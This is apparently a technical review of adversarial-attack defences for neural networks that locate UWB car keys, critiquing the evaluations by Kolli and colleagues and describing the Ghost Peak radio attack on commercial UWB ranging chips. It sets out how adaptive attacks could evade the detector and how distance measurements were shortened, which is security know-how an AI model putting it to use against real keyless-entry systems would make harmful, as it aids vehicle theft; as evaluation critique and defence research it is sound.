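The attacker in these experiments adds a chosen value to every tap of all six responses at once. Someone who had taken over the data link between the sensors and the car's computer could do that. A transmitter in a car park could hardly do it, because its signal would reach each receiver through a different channel.

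### Measuring how unusual an input is

The detector runs each input through the four blocks twice and compares the results. Let f(x, θ) be the joined output of the blocks with their normal settings, and f(x, θ₀) the output with the momentum of the batch normalisation set to zero. The difference and its length are

γ = f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀)

d = ‖γ‖

Momentum controls how much of the old averages the layer keeps when it updates them. Kolli and colleagues don't say what zero momentum does, but their model is a tflite file, which suggests that they used TensorFlow. Under TensorFlow's convention, a layer with zero momentum replaces the old averages with those of the current data. On this reading, d measures how far the input's statistics are from those of the training data. The distance should be near zero for a clean input and larger for a perturbed one.

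For this to work, the distances for clean samples have to be very small. The detector passes only samples with a distance of at most 0.2, and γ appears to have one entry per tap, because the repair formula below multiplies γ-dependent factors with the taps. A total distance of 0.2 over 6,144 entries means a typical difference of about 0.0026 per entry, while normalised values usually have a spread of about 1. A single response would rarely match the training averages so closely. One possible explanation is that Kolli and colleagues computed the statistics over a batch of test samples, although they describe x as a single sample. If so, the distances would be larger in a real car, where the detector has to check one response at a time.

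### Two thresholds, one of them idle

The distance then serves as a temperature. A softmax with a low temperature exaggerates the differences between its inputs, and one with a high temperature flattens them. With y as the six probabilities from the network's own softmax, an auxiliary softmax computes

ŷᵢ = exp(yᵢ / d) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / d)

Its largest output is the confidence score. The detector treats an input as clean only if d is below 0.2 and the confidence is above 0.98. Kolli and colleagues took both thresholds from their plots for clean samples.

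The second condition makes the first redundant. The confidence is highest when the network puts all its probability on one class, so that y = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Even then, it exceeds 0.98 only if

exp(1/d) / (exp(1/d) + 5) > 0.98

which requires exp(1/d) > 245, or d < 1/ln 245 ≈ 0.182. An input with a distance of exactly 0.2 can reach a confidence of 0.967 at most. Every input that passes the confidence test has therefore passed the distance test already, and the threshold of 0.2 never decides a case.

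The limit is lower when the network's confidence is lower. If the network gives its first choice a probability of 0.8 and divides the rest equally, the distance must be below 0.138, and for a first choice of 0.5 it must be below 0.073. The detector thus flags low-confidence inputs as well as unusual ones, so to evade it an attacker needs the network to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

The auxiliary softmax cannot correct a wrong label. Dividing every entry by the same positive number doesn't change which class ranks highest, so any correction has to come from changing the input.

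### The repair formula

When the detector flags an input, the system rescales the taps and classifies the result:

x′ = x · (σ(γ) − sgn(γ))

Here σ(γ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ)) is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The function sgn(γ) is +1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 at zero. At γ = 2, the factor is 0.881 − 1 = −0.119, which shrinks the tap to about 12% of its original magnitude and reverses its sign. At γ = −2, the factor is 0.119 + 1 = 1.119, which enlarges the tap by about 12%.

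| γ | Factor | Effect on the tap |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.000 | unchanged |
| −2 | 1.119 | slightly larger |
| −0.1 | 1.475 | half as large again |
| 0 | 0.500 | halved |
| 0.1 | −0.475 | halved and reversed |
| 2 | −0.119 | nearly removed, and reversed |
| 10 | −0.000 | removed |

Kolli and colleagues call this clipping, but the formula sets no upper or lower limit on a tap. When the differences are large, it deletes taps with a positive γ and keeps those with a negative γ. They use the sign of γ as a guide back to the correct class but don't explain why it should be one.

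The smallest differences cause the largest distortions, because the factor jumps from 1.5 to −0.5 as γ passes through zero. When Kolli and colleagues switched off the detector and repaired every input, accuracy on clean samples was still 89%, compared with 93% for the undefended network. This is surprising because the formula should badly distort clean samples, whose differences are near zero. Perhaps the six positions are easy to tell apart even in badly distorted responses, or perhaps the code differs from the printed formula.

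### Reported detection and accuracy

The detection rate was 98% on clean samples and 98% to 99% at every level of attack for FGSM, BIM and PGD. If the clean figure is the share of clean samples that the detector let through, the detector raised about five false alarms in 230 samples. As a baseline, Kolli and colleagues list detection rates without their mechanism of 62% to 66% for FGSM and 77% to 79% for the other attacks, but they don't explain how they measured detection without a detector. The baseline also has two values for the clean samples, 65% and 78%, although those samples were unperturbed and the network was the same.

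The next table gives classification accuracy in per cent for selected budgets. The last column is the mean over all 15 levels, including the clean one.

| Network and attack | ε = 0 | 0.71 | 1.43 | 2.86 | 5 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, FGSM | 93 | 80 | 67 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 22.7 |
| Undefended, BIM or PGD | 93 | 80 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 76.5 |
| Adversarially trained, FGSM | 57 | 38 | 23 | 22 | 22 | 19 | 24.7 |
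| Adversarially trained, BIM | 59 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 21.9 |
| Adversarially trained, PGD | 72 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 21.6 |
| Defended, FGSM | 92 | 83 | 77 | 56 | 70 | 90 | 78.0 |
| Defended, BIM | 92 | 84 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82.8 |
| Defended, PGD | 92 | 83 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82.7 |

Accuracy here counts all 230 samples, including those the network got wrong before any attack. Every error lowers it by the same amount, whatever the consequences. An owner at the left door would hardly notice if the car placed them at the right door, but someone outside might be able to drive away if the car placed them on the driver's seat. Kolli and colleagues give no breakdown by position.

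### How a gain of 6 points became 61

In the preprint, Kolli and colleagues claim that the defence improves mean accuracy by 55.33 percentage points under FGSM and 6.3 points under BIM and PGD. In the conference paper, they claim improvements of 53.3 and 60.9 points. The improvements differ because they subtracted different figures from the defended network's accuracies, which are identical in the two versions.

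The preprint calculates the gains by subtracting the undefended network's means, which gives 55.3 points for FGSM (78.0 − 22.7) and 6.3 for BIM (82.8 − 76.5). The conference paper subtracts the adversarially trained network's means instead, which gives 53.3 points for FGSM (78.0 − 24.7) and 60.9 for BIM (82.8 − 21.9). The new baseline hardly changes the gain under FGSM but makes the gain under BIM almost ten times larger, because adversarial training lowered the network's mean under BIM from 76.5 to 21.9. That drop accounts for 54.6 of the 60.9 points.

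Adversarial training lowered the car-key network's accuracy on clean data by 21 to 36 points, much more than it normally does. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a large image classifier on attacked images and lost less than one point of accuracy on clean ones. Under BIM and PGD, the car-key network's accuracy fell to 18%, about the same as guessing among six equally common positions.

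Kolli and colleagues had only 231 training samples and a very small network, and trained at three fixed values of the budget ε: 0, 5 and 10. Kurakin and colleagues found that larger networks tend to gain more robustness, and that training at one fixed ε protects only against that ε, so they drew a new value at random for each example. The small dataset, the small network or the fixed budgets could explain why adversarial training failed. Because it failed so badly, comparing the new defence with it is weak evidence of whether the defence is better than adversarial training done well.

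### Iterative attacks that stop short

FGSM reduces the undefended network's accuracy to 6%, but BIM and PGD never reduce it below 75%. BIM's first step follows the same gradient as FGSM, and its later steps can correct the direction, so with suitable settings it should reduce accuracy at least as much. In the experiments of Kurakin and colleagues, FGSM reduced an undefended image classifier's accuracy to between 31% and 37%, and BIM reduced it to between 26% and 31% over a similar range of perturbation sizes.

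*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this reversal, in which a single-step attack beats an iterative one, first among its warning signs and says the iterative attack has probably become stuck. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says the reversal often means the iterative attack was applied incorrectly.

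The cause may be that the steps were too short. BIM moves each tap by α per step, so after T steps no tap has moved by more than T · α, however large the budget ε. If T · α is below ε, raising ε changes nothing. The accuracy under BIM stays at exactly 75% from ε = 1.43 to ε = 10, as it would if T · α were no more than 1.43.

The FGSM results give an estimate of the total length of the BIM steps. Accuracy under FGSM was 80% at ε = 0.71 and 67% at ε = 1.43, and linear interpolation gives 75%, the level of the BIM plateau, at ε = 0.99. The plateau is therefore about what a total step length of 1 would produce, such as ten steps of 0.1. This estimate also fits the defended network fairly well, since interpolating its FGSM results gives about 81% at ε = 1 and its BIM plateau is 82%.

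This is an inference, because Kolli and colleagues give neither the step size nor the number of steps, and refer to a survey for the details of their attacks (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*). If it is right, the 13 levels from 1.43 upwards repeat a single experiment with a budget of about 1, and the reported means count that experiment 13 times. The results would then not show how well either network withstands an iterative attack with a budget of 2.

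This mistake is easy to avoid. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step and increased the number of steps with ε, so that the attack could always reach the edge of its budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations and checking that the attack does not get stronger. They also see little point in running both BIM and PGD, and the two gave the same accuracy at every level on the undefended car-key network.

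### Gradient masking

A less innocent explanation is gradient masking, which means that the network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial inputs even though such inputs exist. An attacker who follows the gradient fails, and the network looks robust. Athalye and colleagues use the name obfuscated gradients for cases in which the design of a defence makes this inevitable, and they distinguish three causes:

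- shattered gradients, when an operation has no derivative or a misleading one;
- stochastic gradients, when the defence makes random choices at test time;
- vanishing or exploding gradients, when a very long chain of computation shrinks or inflates the signal.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, whose developers had all evaluated them against white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

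Gradient masking is not a convincing explanation for the results on the undefended car-key network. FGSM needs a useful gradient at the clean input and evidently had one, since it cut accuracy to 6%. BIM starts from the same input, so masking could have hindered it only if the gradients became misleading after a step or two. That is unlikely because the network is close to linear, so its gradient changes little from one input to another.

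The defended network, by contrast, has shattered gradients in the sense of Athalye and colleagues, for two reasons. The repair formula contains the sgn function, whose derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The detector adds a branch, since inputs on one side of the threshold pass through unchanged and those on the other side are rescaled. A standard attack on the complete system could fail because of the shattered gradients alone.

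### Accuracy that rises with the budget

Under FGSM, the defended network's accuracy falls from 92% on clean samples to 56% at ε = 2.86, then climbs back to 90% at ε = 10. An attacker with a budget of 10 can also use a perturbation of 2.86, so the network's accuracy at a budget of 10 is at most 56%, not 90%. Carlini et al. and Athalye et al. both treat a success rate that fails to grow with the budget as a sign of a faulty attack.

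Kolli and colleagues attribute the recovery to the sigmoid in the repair formula, which is plausible. As the perturbation grows, γ presumably grows with it and each factor approaches 0 or 1. The formula then deletes some taps and leaves the others unchanged, whereas at medium budgets it also reverses and stretches taps. This would explain the recovery when the attacker designs the perturbation without considering the repair step. An attacker who anticipates the deletion could put the perturbation's effect into the taps that remain.

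Label leaking may also contribute. Kurakin and colleagues discovered this effect when some networks trained on FGSM examples classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to choose the direction of its perturbation, which is simple and predictable enough that a network can learn to infer the label from it. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) describes the symptom as higher accuracy at large perturbations than at small ones, which is the pattern here.

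The car-key defence does not train on attacked samples, so the standard explanation does not apply directly, but something similar could still happen. In a nearly linear network, the signs of the FGSM perturbation depend mainly on the true position and the closest competing class, so all samples from one position receive much the same pattern. At ε = 10 that pattern is strong, and the repair step could turn it into evidence for the correct answer. This is also an inference, which a further experiment could test.

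To avoid leaking, Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing the attack from the predicted label instead of the true one. That would change little here, because the two agree on 93% of clean samples. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports leaking in attacks that did not use the true label. A better test would aim each perturbation at a randomly chosen wrong position. If accuracy at ε = 10 then fell well below 90%, the true label had been leaking.

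Kolli and colleagues use label leaking to explain a different result, the adversarially trained network's poor accuracy on clean samples. But label leaking raises accuracy on attacked samples, and this network's accuracy on those samples only fell as the attack budget grew.

### An attack that knows about the defence

An adaptive attack would answer most of these questions. Carlini and colleagues consider it the most important part of any paper proposing a defence, and see very little use in tests against attackers who are unaware of the defence. Their reasoning follows the old cryptographic rule of assuming that the enemy knows how the system works and keeping only a replaceable key secret. The rule suits cars well, because every car of the same model would presumably carry the same 162 kB file.

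*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how to construct adaptive attacks against thirteen published defences. The attacker studies the paper and code for possible weaknesses, writes a loss function that gradient descent might optimise successfully, and revises it after each failed attempt. An attacker targeting the car-key system has at least two obvious routes.

One option is to attack through the repair step. Athalye and colleagues deal with shattered gradients using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the system normally in the forward direction but replaces the part that shatters the gradients with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Here the attacker could compute the factors for the current input, treat them as constants while taking the gradient, and recompute them after each step. The approximation is very accurate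 for large γ, because the factors are almost constant there.

The other is to avoid triggering the detector. An input that passes as clean goes straight to the undefended network, so the attacker needs a perturbation that produces a confident wrong answer while keeping the distance under 0.18. One way to search for it is to maximise

L(θ, x + r, y) − λ · max(0, d(x + r) − 0.18)

where λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large distance. It may turn out that no perturbation can do both. The detector caught 99% of FGSM samples even at ε = 0.71, but those perturbations made no attempt to keep the distance small.

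Neither route needs much computing power. Test-time defences, which adjust the input or the network as each sample arrives, often run an optimisation for every input and can be hundreds of times slower than the network alone. Kolli and colleagues avoided per-input optimisation so that their system could run in a car. This also removes two of the main obstacles to attacking such defences, which are the long running time and the gradients that vanish over many iterations.

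Even with a perfect detector, the car would need a rule for handling flagged inputs. Kolli and colleagues suggest that the system could discard them without classifying them. An attacker who can perturb the data could then lock the owner out at will, using any change large enough to trigger the detector, however crude.

### How similar defences fared

Kolli and colleagues present their method as an alternative to a group of test-time defences for images. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) had re-examined nine of these defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, using attacks adapted to each. Kolli and colleagues cite this study but do not report its findings, and they discuss six of the nine defences as related work. The table gives the percentage accuracy of those six on small colour photographs under attack. The last column gives the accuracy of the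 same network without the test-time defence.

| How the defence works | Reported by its developers | Measured by Croce and colleagues | Network without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds a layer that settles into a stable state | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| corrects the network's internal activations (smaller budget) | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| perturbs the input away from all classes at once | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
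| pushes the input towards the predicted class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| cleans the input with the help of an attack detector | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| cleans the input using learned image structure | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |

Four of the six made the network weaker, one had no effect, and one raised accuracy from 0% to 5.6%. Croce and colleagues found that the developers had overestimated the accuracy of all nine.

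One of the remaining three closely resembles the car-key case. Its developers found that FGSM was often stronger than PGD, and reported an accuracy of 51%. Croce and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 3.7% by averaging the attack's gradients over the intermediate stages of the cleaning process and running it for 1,000 steps. A defence with this pattern of results can therefore offer very little protection, although this case does not prove that the car-key defence would fail in the same way.

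### Checks for a robustness evaluation

Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist based on such experiences, and Croce and colleagues extended it to cover defences that act at test time. The table shows the most relevant checks applied to the car-key study.

| Check | Result for the car-key defence |
|---|---|
| Report accuracy on clean inputs | done: 92%, compared with 93% undefended |
| Attack the complete system with knowledge of the defence | not reported |
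| An iterative attack is at least as strong as a single step | failed on the undefended network: 75% compared with 6% accuracy |
| A larger budget gives more successful attacks | failed: defended accuracy rises from 56% to 90% under FGSM |
| A very large budget brings accuracy down to guessing or below | failed: 90% or 82% at the largest budget |
| More iterations do not help the attacker | not reported, and the number of iterations is missing |
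| Attacks that use only the output, and random noise of the same size | not reported |
| Error rates of the detector over a range of thresholds | one pair of thresholds only |
| Publish code and trained models | neither mentioned |

Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list blindly, because some useless defences would pass every check and some of the strongest fail a few. Most of the failed checks here concern the attacks, so the defence's true robustness is unknown.

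*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still starts from this checklist when it measures the robustness of image classifiers as part of a study of privacy. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one that searches for small perturbations that lead to a chosen wrong class, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. AutoAttack sets its own step sizes and checks that its attacks have converged, which removes the most likely problem with the car-key results.

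AutoAttack would be a good test for the undefended network, and would probably settle whether the true accuracy is nearer 6% or 75%. It would not be enough for the defended network. Croce and colleagues caution that AutoAttack was built for networks that stay fixed at test time. By default, it also returns the original image whenever it fails to find an adversarial one, so anyone who transfers its output to another system may be testing mostly clean inputs.

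For defences that adapt at test time, Croce and colleagues recommend first trying perturbations that fool, or nearly fool, the underlying network, and then attacks that see only the system's outputs. The next step is the strongest gradient attack on the complete system, using BPDA where the gradients fail, and the last is an attack written for the particular defence. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker should average over them or fix them, but this is unnecessary for the car-key system, which makes none.

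## Locating a car key from computed features

In 2024, Kolli and colleagues returned to the car-key problem with a network that classifies the same six positions from eight computed features per sensor instead of the taps. It has no detector or repair step. This time, they wanted a network whose units make it resistant to attacks, without adversarial training or extra computation for each input.

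Kolli and colleagues' main result, a 67% gain under FGSM, appears only at some perturbation budgets. They tabulate accuracy only at ε = 0.1, where BIM cuts it to 9% for the proposed network and 12% for an ordinary one.

### Forty-eight inputs

The eight features of each CIR are:

- overall energy, total power and spectral power;
- the ratio of the first path's amplitude to the strongest path's, and the delay between the two;
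- the width of the first path and its prominence, meaning how far the peak stands out from its surroundings;
- the distance to the key.

Each sample consists of 48 numbers from six sensors. Kolli and colleagues collected 600 samples in varied surroundings, trained on 300 and tested on the other 300, so each test sample accounts for a third of a percentage point of accuracy. They also ran cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn for testing.

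In ten-fold cross-validation on clean samples, an ordinary network with two layers of 32 neurons reached 95.6%, and the best network reached 98.4%. Kolli and colleagues compare this with 92% for the raw-CIR network and attribute a gain of 6 points to the features. They call the two data sets the same, but their 2022 raw-CIR study had only 461 samples, so some of the gain may come from more data. They also don't mention keeping any surroundings out of training, so the 98% may not hold in a new car park.

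### Units that respond only near a centre

An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum, which keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of the weights. A radial basis function (RBF) unit instead measures how far the input is from a learned point, its centre c, and its response fades with that distance:

φ(x) = exp(−γ‖x − c‖)

γ sets how fast the response fades with distance from the centre. With γ = 0.2, the response is 1 at the centre, 0.37 at a distance of 5 and 0.02 at a distance of 20. The "multi-RBF" version adds several such responses, with γ between 0.1 and 0.3.

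RBF units are attractive because of how they behave far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input pushes a standard network's confidence in some class towards 100%. In an RBF network with K classes, every class probability instead approaches 1/K, or 16.7% for six car positions. Their proof of this covers a network without constant terms, but the car-key network has a batch-normalisation layer after the RBF layer, which adds a constant shift. Inputs far from every centre could therefore all be assigned the same position.

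A classifier can still be wrong when its confidence is low. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network with FGSM, it misclassified 55.4% of the handwritten digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. A system can reject such low-confidence inputs, and *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) adds a threshold for doing so. Kolli and colleagues have no rejection option and report only accuracy, which counts low-confidence and high-confidence mistakes equally.

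### Making small changes count for less

The L4 variant of the network measures distance differently:

‖x − c‖₄ = (Σ |xⱼ − cⱼ|⁴)^(1/4)

The fourth power makes large differences dominate and small ones contribute almost nothing, which should help against an attacker who changes every input slightly. If all 48 inputs move by 0.1, the Euclidean distance to a centre changes by at most 0.1 × √48 = 0.69, and the L4 distance by at most 0.1 × 48^(1/4) = 0.26. With γ = 0.3, these changes could raise a Euclidean unit's response by up to 23% and an L4 unit's by up to 8%.

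De Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, had taken the idea to its limit by using the max norm, under which the distance changes by at most 0.1 regardless of the number of inputs. His network classified about 93% of handwritten digits correctly under iterative attacks at ε = 0.3. However, he suspects that its gradients gave the attacks little useful information, which is again the gradient-masking problem.

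In the car-key network, the batch-normalisation layers before and after the RBF layer can undo much of this protection. The first divides each feature by its spread, so a change of 0.1 at the input may be far larger when it reaches an RBF unit. The second can turn small differences in the RBF responses back into large ones.

### Two heads and a gradient sign

The proposed network combines multi-RBF units, the L4 distance and a second output. Kolli and colleagues add random Gaussian noise to each training sample and pass it through the RBF layers. One head then reconstructs the clean sample, and the other names the position. The layers they share therefore have to keep information that survives noise and also separates the six positions. The classification head trains on the usual cross-entropy loss, and the reconstruction head on a sum of two terms:

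L = L_rec + L_adv

L_rec = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

L_adv = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − sign(∇J)ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a clean sample, x̂ᵢ is its reconstruction, N is the number of samples and J is the cost function. The loss includes the sign of a gradient, which is the core of FGSM. This is odd because Kolli and colleagues say the network needs no adversarial training.

As printed, though, L_adv would have no effect on training. It compares the clean sample with a list of +1s and −1s, and the network's parameters influence it only through the sign function, which has no useful derivative for gradient descent. Kolli and colleagues describe the term in words as the squared error between the true sample and the adversarial one. That version would have no effect either, because an FGSM sample differs from the original by ε in every feature, so the squared error is always ε².

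The term would matter if the network received the perturbed sample and had to reconstruct the clean one. That would be adversarial training of the reconstruction head, close in form to the objective of Goodfellow and colleagues, who give clean and perturbed inputs equal weight:

½ · J(θ, x, y) + ½ · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), y)

So either the term does nothing or the network did have adversarial training. Kolli and colleagues describe a version of the two-headed network without the term but leave that version out of their table of accuracy under attack, so the table cannot show how much the term contributed.

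### Judged by the worst attack

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The clean figures come from ten-fold cross-validation and the others from attacks at ε = 0.1.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 16 | 12 | 21 | 12 |
| Single RBF | 91.5 | 1.3 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Multi-RBF | 98.4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Multi-RBF with L4 distance and noise | 97.2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
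| Proposed, two heads and L_adv | not given | 53 | 9 | 59 | 9 |

The network with the best clean accuracy, 98%, falls to between 1% and 8% under attack. The proposed robust network is a different one, and its clean accuracy has not been published. The most similar network with a published clean accuracy, which has two heads and noise but no L4 distance, scored 93.0%.

All three networks that rely on RBF units alone did worse than the ordinary network under every attack. RBF units may still improve robustness in other forms. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested models that use every training sample as a centre and learn only the weights. These models lost accuracy more gradually than standard neural networks, with advantages of up to 40 percentage points on tasks with several classes.

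Yadav and colleagues also give the right definition for comparing networks over several attacks:

robust accuracy = 1 − P( some r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε makes the classifier label x + r wrongly )

A sample counts as safe only if no permitted perturbation makes the network misclassify it. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, and the lowest limit is the best estimate. The averages over the three attacks, 40% for the proposed network and 16% for the ordinary one, overstate robustness because a real attacker would use the strongest attack, BIM.

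By this standard, the proposed network's robust accuracy is at most 9% and the ordinary network's at most 12%. Both could be lower, because different attacks may fool different samples and Kolli and colleagues report only totals. The 3-point difference amounts to nine samples out of 300, too few to rank the two networks. Random guessing would score about 17% if the positions are equally common.

At ε = 0.1, the proposed network gains 37 points under FGSM and 38 under PGD, but loses 3 under BIM. The abstract nevertheless gives the gain as 37% for both BIM and PGD, and the conclusion lists the gains for FGSM and PGD but omits BIM. The 67% figure comes from a plot over many perturbation budgets, at what Kolli and colleagues call "certain ranges" of the attack's magnitude.

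The 59% under PGD is weak evidence too, because BIM had already found successful perturbations for 91% of samples within the same budget. PGD was weaker than BIM on all five networks, and the weakest attack of all on four of them. De Alfaro saw something similar on a standard digit network, which kept 67% accuracy under his PGD but only 0.06% under an iterative sign attack. He thinks his PGD was weaker because it followed the gradient itself, which concentrates the change on a few inputs, while the sign attack moved every input. Kolli and colleagues don't give their settings, so it is unclear whether the same thing happened here.

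The proposed network's 53% under FGSM and 9% under BIM look like the result of training on single-step perturbations. De Alfaro trained a standard network on FGSM digits at ε = 0.3, and it resisted FGSM of that size but not smaller steps of 0.1. If the same happened here, L_adv had an effect, and the network was adversarially trained after all.

Kolli and colleagues concentrate on FGSM because, they argue, UWB pulses follow one another too quickly for an attacker to compute anything more elaborate in real time. But an attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance, using as many iterations as needed. An attacker who intercepts the features on their way to the classifier only has to finish before the classification is due, and a few iterations on an 82 kB model take little computation.

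### Features that no signal could produce

All these attacks changed the 48 features directly, as Ftaimi and Mazri did with their 41. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls these attacks unconstrained. A constrained attack permits only feature vectors that satisfy the rules of the domain, and a problem-space attack changes the real object, which here is the waveform. Finding an object that matches a perturbed feature vector is hard. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Several waveforms may share the same features, and some feature vectors match no waveform.

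The second case arises easily, as with the eight-tap response (10, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5). Its energy is 116.5, and its mean power is an eighth of that, 14.56. The first path is also the strongest, so the amplitude ratio is 1 and the delay between them is 0. An FGSM step of 0.1 on these four features might produce the following vector.

| Feature | Before | After | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 116.5 | 116.6 | eight times the new power is only 115.7 |
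| Mean power | 14.56 | 14.46 | an eighth of the new energy is 14.58 |
| First-to-strongest amplitude ratio | 1 | 0.9 | needs a stronger path at least one tap later |
| Delay to the strongest path | 0 | 0.1 taps | too short for a separate path |

No set of eight taps has these features. To lower the ratio to 0.9 by adding a reflection at the fourth tap, an attacker would have to raise that tap from 1 to 11.1. The delay would then rise to 3 taps and the energy to 239. The perturbation-to-signal ratio would be −0.6 dB, so changing one feature by 0.1 would require a transmission almost as strong as the signal.

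Impossible vectors may also exaggerate how fragile the networks are. Energy and power rise and fall together in every real response, so training hardly restricts how a network weighs one against the other. Suppose both are rescaled to the same units and a network multiplies energy by 5 and power by −5. On real data the two contributions cancel, but if FGSM raises energy by 0.1 and lowers power by 0.1, the score rises by 1. Overall energy, total power and spectral power probably measure much the same thing, so this could happen with several pairs of features at each of the six sensors.

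A radio attacker has no reason to keep every feature within 0.1 of its original value. The added reflection changes the delay by 3 taps, and a false early peak could change the ratio, delay, width and distance together. Accuracy at ε = 0.1 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on accuracy against a transmitter. Kolli and colleagues don't say how they scaled their inputs. If the inputs were unscaled, with distance in metres, 0.1 would be 10 cm of distance but a tenth of the full range of the amplitude ratio.

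The experiment fits an attacker who has broken into the car's internal network and can rewrite the features after the sensors have computed them. Simple checks would help against this attacker. The computer could reject a sample if energy and power disagree, or if the ratio is below 1 while the delay is zero. An attacker who knows the checks can work around them, so a fair test would need a constrained attack, which keeps each altered sample valid. Yadav and colleagues use such an attack on tabular data.

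A transmitter has to add its perturbation before the features are computed. Kolli and colleagues computed their features from raw CIRs, so they could have perturbed the taps and recomputed all eight features before each classification. The position of the strongest path changes in jumps, so it would not have a useful gradient, but an attack that uses only the network's output would not need one.

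## Radio attacks that alter the measured impulse response in ranging

Every attack described so far changed numbers inside a computer. Researchers have also used only a transmitter to change the impulse response measured by commercial UWB chips, though they targeted the measured distance, not a classifier. In the best-known case, the *Ghost Peak* attack (Leu, Camurati and colleagues, 2021) shortened about 2% to 4% of the distances that Apple devices measured, by up to 12.45 m. The researchers could not choose the size of the reduction.

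### Two-way ranging

Two radios rarely share a clock, so they measure distance by exchanging messages. The first device sends a message, and the second answers after a delay T_reply, which it also reports. The first device measures the total time T_round and computes

d = c(T_round − T_reply)/2

where c is the speed of light. If the answer appears to arrive earlier by Δ, T_round shrinks by Δ and the distance by cΔ/2. Each nanosecond therefore takes 15 cm off the distance. To make a phone 12 m away appear to touch the car, an attacker has to move the arrival by 80 ns, or about 80 taps on a chip with one tap per nanosecond.

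The formula is sensitive to clock errors. With a reply time of one millisecond, two clocks that differ by 20 parts per million produce an error of 20 ns, or 3 m. Many devices therefore use double-sided ranging, in which the first device sends a third message and both devices measure a round trip. Ignoring the small remaining clock errors, the distance is

d ≈ c(T_round1 + T_round2 − T_reply1 − T_reply2)/4

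If the second message appears to arrive early by Δ, the first device also sends its reply early. Both round trips shrink, and the measured distance falls by cΔ/2. If the third message appears early, only one round trip shrinks and the measured distance falls by cΔ/4, so the message would have to appear 160 ns early to reduce the distance by 12 m.

### The scrambled timestamp sequence

Because a reflection can be stronger than the direct path, a receiver typically searches backwards from the strongest peak in the CIR to find the first path. If the receiver correlates against the preamble, the publicly known sequence at the start of each packet, an attacker can exploit this search by sending a copy of the preamble early, which looks like a genuine first path.

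IEEE 802.15.4z, a 2020 amendment to the UWB standard, addresses this with the scrambled timestamp sequence (STS). The STS is a series of positive and negative pulses, 4,096 in a common configuration, whose signs both devices generate from a shared 128-bit key. Each message uses a new sequence. An attacker who does not know the sequence cannot send it in advance. Copying each pulse as it arrives could shorten the measured distance by less than 60 cm, according to Leu and colleagues, because a pulse lasts only about 2 ns.

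The weak point is how the receiver checks the sequence. Most phones use the standard's high-rate mode, in which pulses arrive 16 ns or less apart and their echoes overlap. The receiver cannot reliably read the pulses one by one, so it correlates the whole signal with the expected sequence. If all 4,096 pulses match, they add up to 4,096 units. An unrelated random sequence of the same strength typically adds up to about √4,096 = 64 units, positive or negative, and a stronger one produces proportionally higher chance peaks. A real first path that has passed through a human body can be as weak as these peaks.

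The IEEE 802.15.4z standard specifies the messages but lets chip makers decide how a receiver detects the first path, and they keep their methods secret. *Security analysis of IEEE 802.15.4z/HRP UWB time-of-flight distance measurement* (Singh et al., 2021) simulated possible receiver designs but did not test any chips. When the receivers were set to miss fewer than 10% of distance measurements in ordinary conditions, attacks succeeded 7% to over 90% of the time. A stricter threshold would stop more attacks but also reject more genuine first paths, for example from a key in somebody's pocket.

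### Ghost Peak on commercial chips

Leu and colleagues transmitted random sequences over genuine ranging messages, without knowing any keys. They tested pairs of devices 5 to 15 m apart indoors with a clear line of sight, where distance measurements were normally off by 10 to 20 cm. The table gives their results.

| Main device attacked | Other device | Largest reduction | Share of measurements shortened |
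|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | HomePod mini | 9.01 m | 2.10% |
| iPhone | iPhone | 12.45 m | 4.08% |
| AirTag | iPhone | 9.09 m | 4.25% |
| iPhone | NXP SR040 | 4.80 m | 1.87% |
| iPhone | NXP SR150 | 9.68 m | 2.15% |
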